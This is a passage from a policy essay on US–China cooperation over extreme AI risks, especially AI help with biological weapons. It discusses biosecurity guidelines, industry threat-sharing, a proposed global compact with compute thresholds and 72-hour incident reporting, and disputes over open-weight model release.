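The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, which American and Chinese scientists agreed on in 2021, show how far this influence reaches. Universities can adopt them on their own, and they ran into trouble only when diplomats had to endorse them in the BWC talks. Collaboration on ordinary research has held up better. American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than those of any other two countries, and China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, though most American safety papers still have no foreign co-author.

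Companies have the most urgent information to exchange. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to tell one another about threats and weaknesses in their models. They can therefore warn each other about services like the one in Anthropic's chikungunya case, but the forum has no Chinese members and so no regular way to warn DeepSeek or Alibaba. In China, 17 companies had signed a separate set of industry safety commitments by the end of 2024. Each group could name a contact person for urgent warnings about biology without agreeing on anything else. American companies would probably first want assurance from Washington that sharing these warnings did not break export rules.

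### Shared concern and its price

In July 2026 the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, argued in a report that governments with very different systems worry about the same four extreme risks: cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that escape control. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a Swiss foundation, summarises the report and adds that almost no government disputes the risk of help with biological and chemical weapons. The three powers' rules and guidance support this.

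The group proposes a global compact that would set a common threshold for the models it covers, require tests before release and set a deadline of about 72 hours for reporting serious incidents. To be covered, a model would have to exceed a training threshold set between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations and have capabilities well beyond those of earlier models. That training threshold is at least ten times the European figure, so it would miss even more of the models that are small but capable. A threshold may be easiest to agree on when it is high enough to exempt most developers.

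The same summary acknowledges that "shared anxiety is not a policy", and later events support this. In May 2026 Bessent said that the United States and China would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. In September the two countries instead announced a dialogue and an incident channel, neither of which prevents anyone from obtaining a model.

Thomas Greminger, who directs GCSP, is more hopeful. In GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), he calls international efforts so far "mostly disjointed and reactive" but argues that a shared sense of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. He notes that states have agreed on a cybercrime convention and an ocean treaty in the past two years, while relations among the great powers were poor.

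Greminger is probably right that rivals can be brought into talks, and the talks of 2026 support this, but they may not stay once a control goes against their interests. For weapons risks, that control would be a limit on open-weight release, which the American action plan promotes, Chinese developers depend on to win users abroad, and WAICO's members intend to build on. None of the forums in the table has set a condition that a developer must meet before publishing a model's parameters. A government would show much more concern by accepting even a short biology test before release, and holding its own companies to it, than by signing another document.
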